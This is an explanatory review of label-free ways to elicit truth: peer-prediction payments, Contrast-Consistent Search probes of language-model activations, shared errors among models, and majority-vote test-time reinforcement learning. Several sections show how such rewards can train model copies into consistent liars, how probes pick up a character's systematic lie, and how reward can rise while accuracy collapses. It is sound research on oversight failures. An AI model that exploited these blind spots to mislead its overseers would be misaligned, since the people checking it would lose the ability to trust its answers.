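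An organiser who knows which town she is in can use such a bonus safely. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) returns to the original scheme, in which the organiser knows the prior. For two positively correlated answers, it shows how to choose a scoring rule under which honesty pays more than any other informative equilibrium. With a further change to the payments, honesty also pays more than the uninformative equilibria. The method requires one signal to be more common than the other. In the running example both are equally common, so relabelling leaves the prior unchanged and knowing it wouldn't help.

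### What "strongly truthful" means

In a *permutation equilibrium*, everyone applies the same relabelling and is otherwise honest. Designers who don't know the prior cannot always make honesty pay more than these equilibria, so they aim for the best remaining guarantee, called *strong truthfulness*. It requires that honesty be a strict equilibrium and pay strictly more than every equilibrium that isn't a permutation of it. Agents then earn less from constant answers, coin flips or merged categories than from honesty. High payments therefore let an organiser infer that the reports are informative, but not that agents who report "good" observed something good.

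The guarantee also covers only average payments. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that people often care about something else, such as a letter grade or a bonus for passing a threshold. One existing payment rule gives a larger reward for agreeing on rarer answers. If 10% of signals are of the rarest kind, someone who always reports that answer wins the top reward on 10% of tasks. An honest person earns more on average but wins the top reward less often, because both she and her partner must see the rare signal.

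Kong and Schoenebeck designed the *Disagreement Mechanism* to get as close to the limit as they could. As in the truth serum, each player gives an answer and a forecast of the others' answers. Because honest players share a prior, those who saw the same signal make the same forecast, and those who saw different signals make different forecasts. The mechanism therefore rewards the group when people with different answers make different forecasts, and penalizes it when people with the same answer do. Noisy or merged reports bring the forecasts closer together and reduce the reward. If everyone relabels the answers in the same way, the same people still give matching answers and the distances between their forecasts don't change, so the reward stays the same.

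Among equilibria in which all players follow the same rule, honest reporting earns the same reward as the permutations and more than the rest. Players who follow different rules can sometimes earn more. For example, in a group with one person for each possible answer, each could give a different answer regardless of her signal. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that the possible gain from using different rules shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

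The same limit appears in Kong and Schoenebeck's work on startup forecasts, *Water from Two Rocks*, where it takes the form of an equation. For every pair of company features and survey answers, the two programs' ideal forecasts satisfy

a(success) × b(success) / r(success) + a(failure) × b(failure) / r(failure) = K.

Here a and b are the two programs' probabilities, r is the base rate, and K is how many times more often the pair occurs than it would if features and answers were independent. The data determine K. If we swap "success" and "failure" throughout, the two terms on the left trade places and the sum is still K. Kong and Schoenebeck therefore call a problem well defined when all its solutions are relabellings of one another. They say that knowing the base rate, or having a few labelled examples, may be enough to choose among the solutions. For example, someone who knows that 10%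 of startups succeed can reject a solution in which 90% do.

### Would people lie in unison?

Most researchers in the field don't regard permutation equilibria as a practical threat. Kong and Schoenebeck call them "unnatural and risky" because they require extreme coordination. *Informed Truthfulness* adds that they pay no more than honesty, and *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms* notes that they take just as much effort. A player has to work out the right answer before she can reverse it, so joint lying saves her no work.

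Under the Dasgupta-Ghosh payment, if a share x of a player's possible partners have flipped their reports, she expects 0.24 × (1 − 2x) for being honest and the negative of that for flipping. Flipping therefore pays more than honesty only when more than half of her possible partners have flipped. Strangers who cannot talk to each other have no obvious way to coordinate on flipping, and they already share a language in which "true" means true.

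But this defence doesn't work for every payment. A payment equal to mutual information stays the same if one player flips her reports alone, so she needs no partners and runs no risk. The only remaining reasons to expect that she won't flip are that she gains nothing and saves no effort by doing so. Neither protects an organiser against someone with an outside motive to mislead.

The meaning of a label can also shift without anybody planning it. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) models graders who form a detailed impression of an essay but may report only "high" or "low". The average impression is 0, and a teacher asks for "high" above 0.1. A grader whose impression is 0.11 knows that part of it is probably her own error, and estimates a 48% chance that another grader's impression will be above 0.1. If graders are paid simply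 for agreeing, she does better to say "low". Once graders like her do so, the threshold for "high" rises, and the same reasoning applies to those just above the new threshold. Eventually everyone says "low". The Dasgupta-Ghosh payment can prevent this collapse, but the threshold may still settle at a different value from the teacher's. Payments for agreement can therefore lead a group away from the intended meaning through small individual adjustments, though this drift differs from a relabelling because it destroys information.

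### The Halloween experiment

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled test of which equilibrium people choose. They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and told them a Halloween story. A group of children visits a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. M&M's make up 20% of the candy at one type of house and 70% at the other, and the rest is gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one piece and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown cannot check these claims, and pays each child based on what all the children claim.

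In all, 1,988 workers played 861 games. Those in the four peer-prediction versions played 20 or 30 rounds with the same partners. They couldn't communicate, but they saw a summary of the others' past claims. Each received $1 plus a bonus equal to her average payment per round.

| Players | What the payment favoured | Average pay for honesty | Games in which players settled on uninformative claims | Games in which all settled on honesty |
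|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Matching: $1.50 on M&M's, $1.20 on gummy bears | $0.91 | About 46% on "M&M's" | 5% at most |
| 3 | Matching: $1.50 on either candy | $0.98 | 36% on "gummy bears" | Under 4% |
| 4 | Being in a majority of three to one | $0.90 | Under 5% on a fixed three-to-one split | None |
| 4 | Near-agreement, with only $0.15 for unanimity | $0.50 | Under 2% on "M&M's" | None |

In the first version, players earned $1.13 on average, more than the $0.91 they would have earned by being honest. When both candies paid the same, players still coordinated by claiming gummy bears, which were slightly more common at 55% of all candy. Players wrote in the exit survey that they had chosen gummy bears for this reason. Making unanimous claims unprofitable stopped players from all making the same claim, but it didn't make them honest. In the two four-player versions, only 20% and 16% of players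 were honest throughout.

Gao and colleagues also paid a separate group a flat $0.90 per round whatever they claimed. Two-thirds of this group were honest in every round. The researchers concluded that peer prediction may do harm where honesty takes no more effort than strategic play. The comparison is imperfect because people on flat pay played alone and saw nobody else's claims.

Gao and colleagues designed the experiment to study uninformative claims, but it also bears on joint lying. They note that in the third version it was an equilibrium for every player to name the candy she had *not* received. Swapping the names of the two candies leaves that version's payment table unchanged, so joint lying would have paid exactly as much as honesty. Joint lying was also an equilibrium in the first version, where it would have paid slightly more than honesty ($0.94 compared with $0.91, calculated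 from the payment table).

Players don't seem to have tried swapping their reports. Gao and colleagues fitted a statistical model that sorted the behaviour in each version into four typical strategies, and in the peer-prediction versions none resembled a swap. The only strategy that did came from the group on flat pay. Players using it claimed M&M's 96% of the time after receiving gummy bears and 16% of the time after receiving M&M's. So the coordination defence was right about these players, partly because in the first two versions always naming the same candy was easier and better paid than lying in unison.

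Several researchers have questioned how far the main result extends. Kong and colleagues argued that reporting a piece of candy takes almost no effort, whereas peer prediction is meant to pay people for work. The players also heard only about the payoffs, but a real surveyor would have told them that honesty was an equilibrium. Gao and colleagues themselves suggested changing partners every round, because repeated play with the same people makes other equilibria possible.

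Other tests have been more favourable. *Informed Truthfulness* cites a 2014 study by Faltings and colleagues in which uninformative equilibria didn't appear to be a problem, perhaps because the many possible answers made it harder to settle on one. Garcin and Faltings (2014), in *Swissnoise*, ran online polls and found that peer prediction could perform about as well as prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. John, Loewenstein and Prelec found in 2012 that psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the truth serum determined their rewards. The researchers couldn't check the admissions, so they inferred greater honesty from the increase. But Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 mechanisms and judged the evidence that they increase truth-telling "limited and generally weak". He attributes part of the difficulty to most mechanisms being too complex to explain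 to participants.

### Copies of one model

The coordination defence relies on the reporters being separate people who would have to find each other. When a developer trains copies of one language model together on rewards for agreeing with one another, the copies share weights, so a training step that makes one copy more likely to reverse its answers does the same to all of them. No copy ever flips alone, so the penalty of −0.24 for doing so never applies. This and the rest of the argument about shared weights below are inferences from how the rewards work.

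Suppose that two copies would agree as often as the two reporters in the running example if both were honest. Each copy now reverses any given answer with probability x, independently of the other. The expected Dasgupta-Ghosh payment is

0.24 × (1 − 2x)².

The payment is 0.24 when the copies are completely honest, falls to 0 when x is one half, and rises again to 0.24 when they reverse every answer. Training that increases the payment will therefore push x down if it starts below one half and up if it starts above. A model that starts by reversing 40% of its answers would become honest, and one that starts by reversing 60% would become a consistent liar. Both earn about 0.01 at the start and 0.24 at the end, so a developer who watched only the payment could not tell the two training runs apart.

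A model that mostly reports its signals honestly before this training begins would therefore become more honest. The two other parts of the defence also still apply, since reversing answers doesn't increase the reward or reduce the work. But this protection depends on where the model starts, because the reward strengthens whichever tendency the model already has, and can do so separately for each subject. If half of the claims in every subject are true, a model that starts out mostly honest about chemistry and mostly reversed about tax law can reach the full reward of 0.24 without correcting its answers about tax law.

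Agents that learn separately face more of the pressure that human players do. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, 2022) studies players who adjust their strategies from round to round under Correlated Agreement. Feng proves that strategies converge to truthful reporting for a family of learners who respond only to their accumulated rewards and exploit what they have learned fully enough. Having "no regret", meaning roughly that in the long run each player does about as well as she could have with any single fixed strategy, isn't enough to guarantee this. When there are two possible answers, the payments stay the same if both players swap them in their reports. So if such learners settle on honesty instead of the swap, something besides the payments, such as the strategies they started with, must explain why.

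## Negation and logical consistency

A developer can compare one model's judgments with each other instead of comparing two reporters. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) does this with a consistency objective, *Contrast-Consistent Search* (CCS), which rewards a truth probe for giving a statement and its negation opposite values. CCS is meant to recover knowledge stored in a language model even when the model's output is false, so it ignores the model's answers and uses only its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text.

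### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

The method starts with yes-or-no questions that have no answer key. For each one, the researcher writes a *contrast pair*, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two is true, but she doesn't need to know which. She runs both texts through the model and records the activations at the end of each, which gives her two vectors, φ⁺ for "Yes" and φ⁻ for "No".

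The texts differ in their last word as well as in truth, so a probe could learn to recognize the word instead of the truth. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues *normalize* the activations by subtracting the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector.

The probe then converts each normalized vector into a probability that the text is true,

p = σ(θ · φ + b),

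where θ is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts θ and b to reduce a loss, which is the average over all pairs of two terms:

consistency = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term penalizes a pair whose two probabilities don't add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this term by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the confidence term penalizes pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. After training, the probe answers each question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and checking whether the result is above 0.5.

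Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with absurd answers to other questions, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. One model's accuracy, UnifiedQA's, dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, starting with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have caused the drop.

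### Every pair can be swapped separately

Suppose a probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "Are cats mammals? No" a probability of 0.2. Exchanging the two values reverses the probe's answer but leaves its loss unchanged:

| | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss | Average | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 | Yes |
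| Swapped | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 | No |

The consistency term equals (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)². Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ changes neither their sum nor their minimum, so the truth and its complete negation have the same loss.

CCS leaves more ambiguity than peer prediction, where a lone reporter usually had to apply the same relabelling to every task to keep her full reward. CCS scores each pair separately, so swapping the labels in one pair doesn't require swapping them in any other. An unrestricted probe can encode any of the 2ⁿ possible labellings of n questions with the same loss, and only one of them is entirely correct.

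Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved two theorems to this effect in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. The first concerns any feature h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If a probe outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text, the two outputs add up to 1 and one of them is 0. Both terms of the loss are then zero, the best possible score, and the probe's answers are the values of h.

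Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, because the sigmoid σ never reaches those values. The second theorem therefore starts with any probe, however imperfect, and any target labelling. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the target, Farquhar and colleagues replace each of its two outputs p with 1 − p. The new probe gives the target's answers and has the same loss as the old one.

This theorem needs a small correction to the confidence term. Replacing 0.9 and 0.2 with 0.1 and 0.8 lowers the original term from 0.04 to 0.01, because the formula rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1, regardless of what is true. Farquhar and colleagues instead square the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.01 in both cases. Exchanging the two values, as in the table, leaves the loss unchanged even without the correction.

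### Bananas, sheds and Alice

The theorems prove that wrong solutions exist, but training might never find them. To test whether it does, Farquhar and colleagues added competing features to prompts that asked whether film reviews were positive or negative. They ended a random half of the prompts with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed", using the same word for both texts in a pair. They trained 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, on the activations of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters.

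The probes classified the reviews well without the extra words. Adding the words reduced accuracy on the reviews to chance (50%), and many probes distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

A probe trained on differences within pairs can detect a word that both texts share. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that this is possible because a model can also represent combinations of features, such as "positive" together with "Banana". Suppose that, along some direction in the activations, the "positive" and "negative" texts are at 1.5 and −1.5 when they end in "Banana", but at 0.5 and −0.5 when they end in "Shed". Normalization subtracts the average of the "positive" texts, 1, and the average of the "negative" texts, −1. This leaves the "Banana" pairs at 0.5 and −0.5 and the "Shed" pairs at −0.5 and 0.5. The two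 values in every pair are now opposite, as the consistency term requires, and the probe can identify the word from their order.

In a second, more realistic experiment, Farquhar and colleagues inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" into each prompt at random, and the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla, but a model trained to follow instructions needed several. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same results without representing Alice's beliefs, by checking whether the word in her opinion matched the word at the end of the text.

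In the third experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a passage, and half of the passages were about companies. The prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who gave wrong answers whenever the topic was a company, and included examples of her doing so, but never stated her opinion about the passage being classified. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answers Alice would give about companies while remaining accurate on other topics. The loss cannot distinguish this systematic lie about one subject from the truth.

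### What a linear probe can learn

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems allow any probe, whereas CCS normally uses a linear one. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, so it can't produce every possible labelling of all questions. Defenders of CCS can therefore argue that the truth is among the few features that are both consistent under negation and easy to read from the activations.

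But linearity restricts the probe very little on the questions used for training. Burns and colleagues trained on 600 questions from most datasets, which gives 1,200 vectors for each wording of the prompt. In GPT-J, one of their models, each vector has 4,096 dimensions. If there are fewer vectors than dimensions and no vector is a linear combination of the others, a linear function can take any values on them. Normalization removes some of this freedom by making the vectors in each group average zero, which rules out answering "yes" to every question or "no" to every question. A linear probe can still fit any other labelling with a loss as close to zero as we like.

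Some real probes overfit their training questions. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a 2023 post by Fabien Roger, reports that the loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.2, the loss a probe would get by always outputting 0.4. These probes often still gave the correct answer, because they tended to assign a higher probability to the right text than to the wrong one.

Linearity matters more for new questions, because an arbitrary labelling of the training questions gives a probe no basis for answering others. To answer new questions well, the probe has to find a direction that corresponds to something the model represents. The direction it finds depends on its *inductive bias*, meaning the kinds of solution that training favours among those that fit equally well.

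Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found that much of this bias comes from the confidence term, which favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. They trained probes on Llama 2 with one term removed at a time:

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
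| Locations of cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| IMDb reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The rule that a statement and its negation must have opposite values therefore added little to what the contrast pairs already provided. Burns and colleagues also applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, to the differences within pairs. Its accuracy averaged 70.1%, about one percentage point less than that of CCS. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) matched or beat CCS's accuracy with several other losses, and so credit the contrast pairs for the method's success.

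All of these methods work best when truth is the most prominent difference between the two texts. That is not the case in COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects. One question gives the statement "A man cut in front of me in the long line" and asks which result is more likely, "I confronted him" or "I smiled at him". Schouten and Bloem found that the most prominent direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. This direction predicted the correct answer about half the time, while the second most prominent did so 70% of the time. A researcher without labels could not tell from the loss that the second direction was the better choice.

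Truth may also correspond to many directions. Roger trained a CCS probe, then another at right angles to it, and so on up to 20, and found that accuracy fell only slightly. He concluded that identifying a model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits of further information. One of the method's developers replied that if the 20 probes sort statements in roughly the same way, they are equivalent for practical purposes. That seems right for someone who only wants answers, because choosing among probes that agree on every question requires no information. Choosing between a probe and its reverse still requires one bit.

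### Removing the distractions

Laurito and colleagues designed *Cluster-Norm* to remove competing features before the probe is trained. They average the two vectors in each pair, sort these averages into clusters, and normalize each cluster separately. Since every pair contains one true and one false text, they expect the average to carry little information about which text is true. The clusters should therefore reflect other features, such as the last word.

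In the numerical example above, the "Banana" pairs and "Shed" pairs would form separate clusters. The method would subtract 1.5 and −1.5 from the "Banana" pairs and 0.5 and −0.5 from the "Shed" pairs, leaving zeros, so the probe could no longer use that direction to identify the word.

Laurito and colleagues tested this on film reviews with Mistral-7B, a smaller model than Chinchilla:

| Distraction | CCS | CCS with Cluster-Norm | Probe trained with labels |
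|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56% | 77% | 85% |

They generally found weaker distractions than Farquhar and colleagues had. On three models, they could not reproduce the result with the anti-capitalist Alice, and ordinary CCS remained accurate. The model and the prompt therefore seem to strongly affect how often a probe picks up a character's answers.

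Cluster-Norm didn't make the probes less sensitive to the wording of instructions. On a set of claims that included common misconceptions, CCS was right 66% of the time with a plain prompt and 76% when the prompt introduced a careful Professor Smith. With Cluster-Norm, the figures were 65% and 76%. Laurito and colleagues say their method cannot separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates. Cluster-Norm also leaves the CCS loss unchanged, so a probe that has found the right feature may still swap "true" and "false".

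### Choosing which answer means "true"

A trained CCS probe sorts the questions into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group gets the answer "yes". Burns and colleagues calculated the accuracy both ways on the test questions and reported the higher figure. A probe that is right on 20% of questions therefore counts as 80% accurate. Fry and colleagues did the same, as did *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* when it compared CCS with a newer label-free method.

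This procedure uses the labels that the method is supposed to do without. It takes only one bit from them, and it is reasonable if the goal is to learn whether the activations contain information about the truth. But when nobody can check the answers, there is no test accuracy to use in choosing between the two.

The one bit of label information used to choose a probe's direction can also make the probe look better than it is. Roger measured untrained linear probes with random weights, and they averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. Any set of random weights is as likely as its exact reverse, which gives the opposite answers, so the average would have been 50% if the labels hadn't been used to choose each probe's direction. A trained probe should therefore have to beat random probes scored in the same way, and Roger found that CCS did.

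A sign chosen on one kind of sentence may also be wrong for another. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes probes trained on simple statements about which country a city is in. In the base versions of two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, these probes gave higher scores to false negated statements than to true ones. They seem to have measured whether the city and country matched, regardless of the word "not", so the false statement "Paris is not in France" would get a high score. Other probes on the same models could distinguish true negated statements from false ones perfectly.

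Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, found a related problem when they changed the question instead of the statement. They used labels to train a probe on the activations of models that had to say whether a response was safe, then asked the models whether it was *unsafe*. With the new question, the probe scored a safe response above an unsafe one 48% of the time, where 50% is chance and 0% would mean that the order was always reversed. They then compared activations for the same input under different instructions and removed the directions that changed, which raised the figure to 89%. Finding those directions took no labels, but the probe's sign still came from its training labels.

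### What "and" can detect

Burns and colleagues describe a way to choose the sign without labels, which they say works in principle if the model can evaluate conjunctions (statements joined by "and"). Suppose the probe puts two statements, p and q, in different groups. If it has sorted them correctly, one is true and the other false, so "p and q" must be false. The researcher runs "p and q" through the model, and whichever group the probe puts it in is the false one.

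The method works because flipping every answer can break the rule for "and":

| p | q | "p and q" | All three answers flipped | Do the flipped answers obey the rule for "and"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false, false, false | Yes |
| true | false | false | false, true, true | No |
| false | true | false | true, false, true | No |
| false | false | false | true, true, true | Yes |

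If p is true and q is false, the flipped answers are that p is false but "p and q" is true, which is impossible. If both are true, the flipped answers are that all three statements are false, which is logically consistent. So the researcher has to use pairs that the probe has put in different groups.

The method can tolerate some mistakes. Suppose that half of the statements are true, and that the probe sorts 80% of all statements correctly, including conjunctions, with independent errors. When it puts two statements in different groups, they really do have opposite truth values 68% of the time. In another 16% of cases both are false, so the conjunction is false 84% of the time. The probe then puts it in the false group with probability

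0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.2 ≈ 0.70,

and a majority over many pairs will almost certainly identify the right group. But this calculation assumes that the probe treats compound sentences as it treats simple ones, and the probes that ignored "not" show how that can fail.

Negation can't detect a flip because a statement and its negation still have opposite values when "true" and "false" trade places everywhere. "And" can help detect one because, after a flip, it follows the rule for "or". "Exactly one of p and q is true" is even more useful, since it exposes a complete flip in all four rows of the truth table. "p or not p" also exposes a complete flip in every case. It is true whether or not p is true, so logic supplies its gold label.

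These tests rely on the logical words having fixed meanings. If "and" swapped meanings with "or", and "true" with "false", every flipped answer would again obey the rules.

Even when the meaning of "and" is fixed, logic alone does not show which simple statements are true. Three statements have eight possible combinations of truth values, and only the four in the first three columns of the table obey the rule for "and". If p is true and q is false, the rule excludes the complete flip but still allows three wrong combinations. For example, a liar could report that p is false, q is true and "p and q" is false. Both simple statements then have the wrong truth value, but the value of the compound follows correctly from them.

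Adding more compound statements doesn't rule out any of the 2ⁿ ways to assign truth values to n logically unrelated statements, because each assignment determines the value of every compound under the rules. The beliefs of a consistent fictional character would be one of these assignments, so Farquhar and colleagues expect methods with further consistency requirements to remain vulnerable to simulated opinions like Alice's.

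## Agreement on shared errors

A listener who learns the rule behind a systematic lie can recover everything the reporter knew. That doesn't work when reporters agree because they made the same mistake. Their signals are wrong, so even their honest reports are wrong, and relabelling can't correct them. A label-free reward can be as high for shared mistakes as for shared knowledge, and sometimes higher.

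### Two readers of one bad reference book

Suppose the two reporters in the running example look up each of the 1,000 claims in the same reference book instead of judging the claims themselves. The book is right about 60% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, and each reporter independently misreads 5% of the entries. A reporter is right if the book is right and she reads it correctly, or if the book is wrong and she misreads it, so she is right on 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59% of claims. The two reporters agree when both read an entry correctly or both misread it, so they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of claims.

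| | Judging independently | Reading the same book |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% and 80% | 59% each |
| Agreement | 74% | 90.5% |
| Information about each other's reports | 0.17 bits | 0.55 bits |
| Information about the truth | 0.53 and 0.28 bits | 0.02 bits each |

The readers know almost nothing about the claims, but they earn about three times as much as the judges.

The book breaks the assumption of conditional independence. If their errors were independent given the truth, two readers who are each right 59% of the time would agree on only 52% of claims. The judges were connected only through the truth, so by the data processing inequality they couldn't share more information with each other than either shared with the truth. The readers are also connected through the book. Each reader's answers carry 0.71 bits about what the book says, so the inequality allows the two readers' answers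 to share 0.55 bits with each other.

Reversing the readers' answers would make them right 41% of the time. Even a listener who knew exactly how the readers worked could not be right more than 60% of the time, which is the accuracy of the book.

A third reporter who ignores the book and is right 90% of the time would agree with each reader on 57% of claims, and her reports would have only 0.015 bits of mutual information with either reader's. Kong's proof that an organiser can rank graders without an answer key assumes that their errors are independent. The two readers share the book's errors, so the ranking would put the most accurate reporter last, and she could raise her reward by following the book.

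### Mistakes that language models share

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may resemble the two readers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both miss a question give the same wrong answer. One pair of related Llama models did so 97% of the time. For Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, the rate was 99.87% across the approximately 22% of questions that both missed. More accurate models tended to have more correlated errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes a measure of model similarity called CAPA and treats such similarity as a problem for using models to supervise one another.

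*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the 160 questions, out of more than 12,000 in the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, that all 37 models answered incorrectly. Each of the 160 had ten options. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. Instead, all 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did on six others. A mistake in the test's answer key would produce the same pattern, so a few such questions are weaker evidence of shared errors than the agreement rates across whole tests.

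Shared errors also limit the accuracy of majority voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, which the paper interprets as evidence that the group "knows" the answer. But if each question has four options, at least one of 15 random guesses would be right 98.7% of the time, so this figure alone is weak evidence of knowledge.

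### Rewarding the most common answer

Samples from a single model have even more in common than answers from different models. In 2025, Zuo and colleagues introduced *test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL), which uses a model's own samples to train it on questions without an answer key. It is called "test-time" because a developer can apply it to the questions on which the model is about to be tested.

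The model writes many solutions to a question. A program extracts the final answer from each and takes the most common one as a *pseudo-label*, a stand-in for the gold label. Each solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters to make the rewarded solutions more likely, and repeats the process with new samples. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) studied a version that handles 16 questions per step and samples 32 solutions to each.

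If the model gives the same answer to a question every time, that answer wins the vote and every sample gets a reward of 1, whether or not the answer is correct. A model facing n questions with k possible answers each can therefore earn the maximum in kⁿ ways, one for every possible answer key. For 1,000 questions with four options, that is about 10⁶⁰² answer keys, of which one is entirely correct. Only 23 others come from relabelling the answers in the correct key the same way for every question. Nearly all the rest are useless to a listener, whatever rule she uses to interpret them.

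Some of these solutions are also very easy to learn. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can earn the full reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. The Dasgupta-Ghosh payment would give no reward for this, but it would still reward a model for memorizing an arbitrary answer key in which each answer appeared equally often.

### A question with a popular wrong answer

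A model might give the same wrong answer to a question 45% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and various other answers 20% of the time. With enough samples, that wrong answer wins the vote.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what happens next. The usual training objective rewards the model but penalizes it for moving too far from its previous behaviour. The best response to this objective multiplies the odds of the winning answer by a constant and shrinks all the others in proportion. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. If the constant is 2, the question develops like this:

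| Round | Wrong answer, rewarded by vote | Right answer, rewarded by vote | Right answer, rewarded by gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45% | 35% | 35% |
| 1 | 62% | 24% | 52% |
| 2 | 77% | 15% | 68% |
| 3 | 87% | 8% | 81% |
| 5 | 96% | 2% | 95% |

The average reward under voting is the share of samples that give the winning answer. A developer would see it rise from 0.45 to 0.96 while accuracy fell from 35% to 2%. If the model had instead started with a 45% chance of giving the right answer and a 35% chance of giving the wrong one, the reward would rise in exactly the same way.

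He and colleagues prove that the model ends up always giving the answer that won the first vote, if this answer keeps winning and each step makes it more likely. They call this *sharpening*, because training strengthens the preference the model already had. They also trained a model on 25 individual mathematics problems, using a reward for confidence instead of votes. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether it was right or wrong.

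Taking more samples doesn't help with a question like this one. The right answer would win the first vote a little under one time in five with 64 samples, but almost never with 1,000. For questions with only two possible answers, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the majority of a very large sample is right if each sample has more than a 50% chance of being right, and wrong if the chance is less than 50%.

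*The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) treats training as a race between the two leading answers, in which luck matters most at the beginning. A few lucky votes can put the runner-up ahead, and the reward then widens its lead. In the simplest version of their theory, the runner-up wins if a normally distributed noise term exceeds the initial gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. The typical size of this noise is proportional to the square root of the training step size. In one of their simulated examples, the runner-up wins 30% of the time. Under the same formula, cutting the step size to a quarter would halve the noise and lower this chance to about 15%. Smaller steps therefore make the answer that starts ahead more likely to win, even if it is wrong.

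Hwang and colleagues tested their theory on three models with multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Because all answers depend on the same parameters, an update to a trailing answer can move the two leaders closer together or further apart. With a correction for this effect, the forecasts they made before training predicted the winners better than a statistical model fitted to the results afterwards. They counted a question as decided when one answer reached 95%. In the question sets they trained on for 300 steps, the answer did not later change on any of the 1,792 decided questions.

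*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for warning signs before this point by tracking how often the winning answer has changed over recent steps. When the changes become rarer on a question whose answers used to compete, one answer is about to take over. The method intervenes on such questions and leaves alone those that one answer has always dominated. This helps when a right answer is narrowly losing, but not when the model was confidently wrong from the start, because then there is no competition to detect.

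Wrong majorities are more common on hard questions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems (49%), and the paper's overall figures imply that it was wrong on about 17% of the others.

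Difficulty also affects how much a model gains from TTRL. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) report in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that TTRL raised a small mathematics model's accuracy from 26% to 95% on the easiest MATH-500 problems and from 22% to 47% on the hardest.

### Gains followed by collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on separate competition problems. At its best, majority-vote training roughly doubled the model's original accuracy on the test problems. On two of the three training sets, it matched the peak accuracy reached with gold labels.

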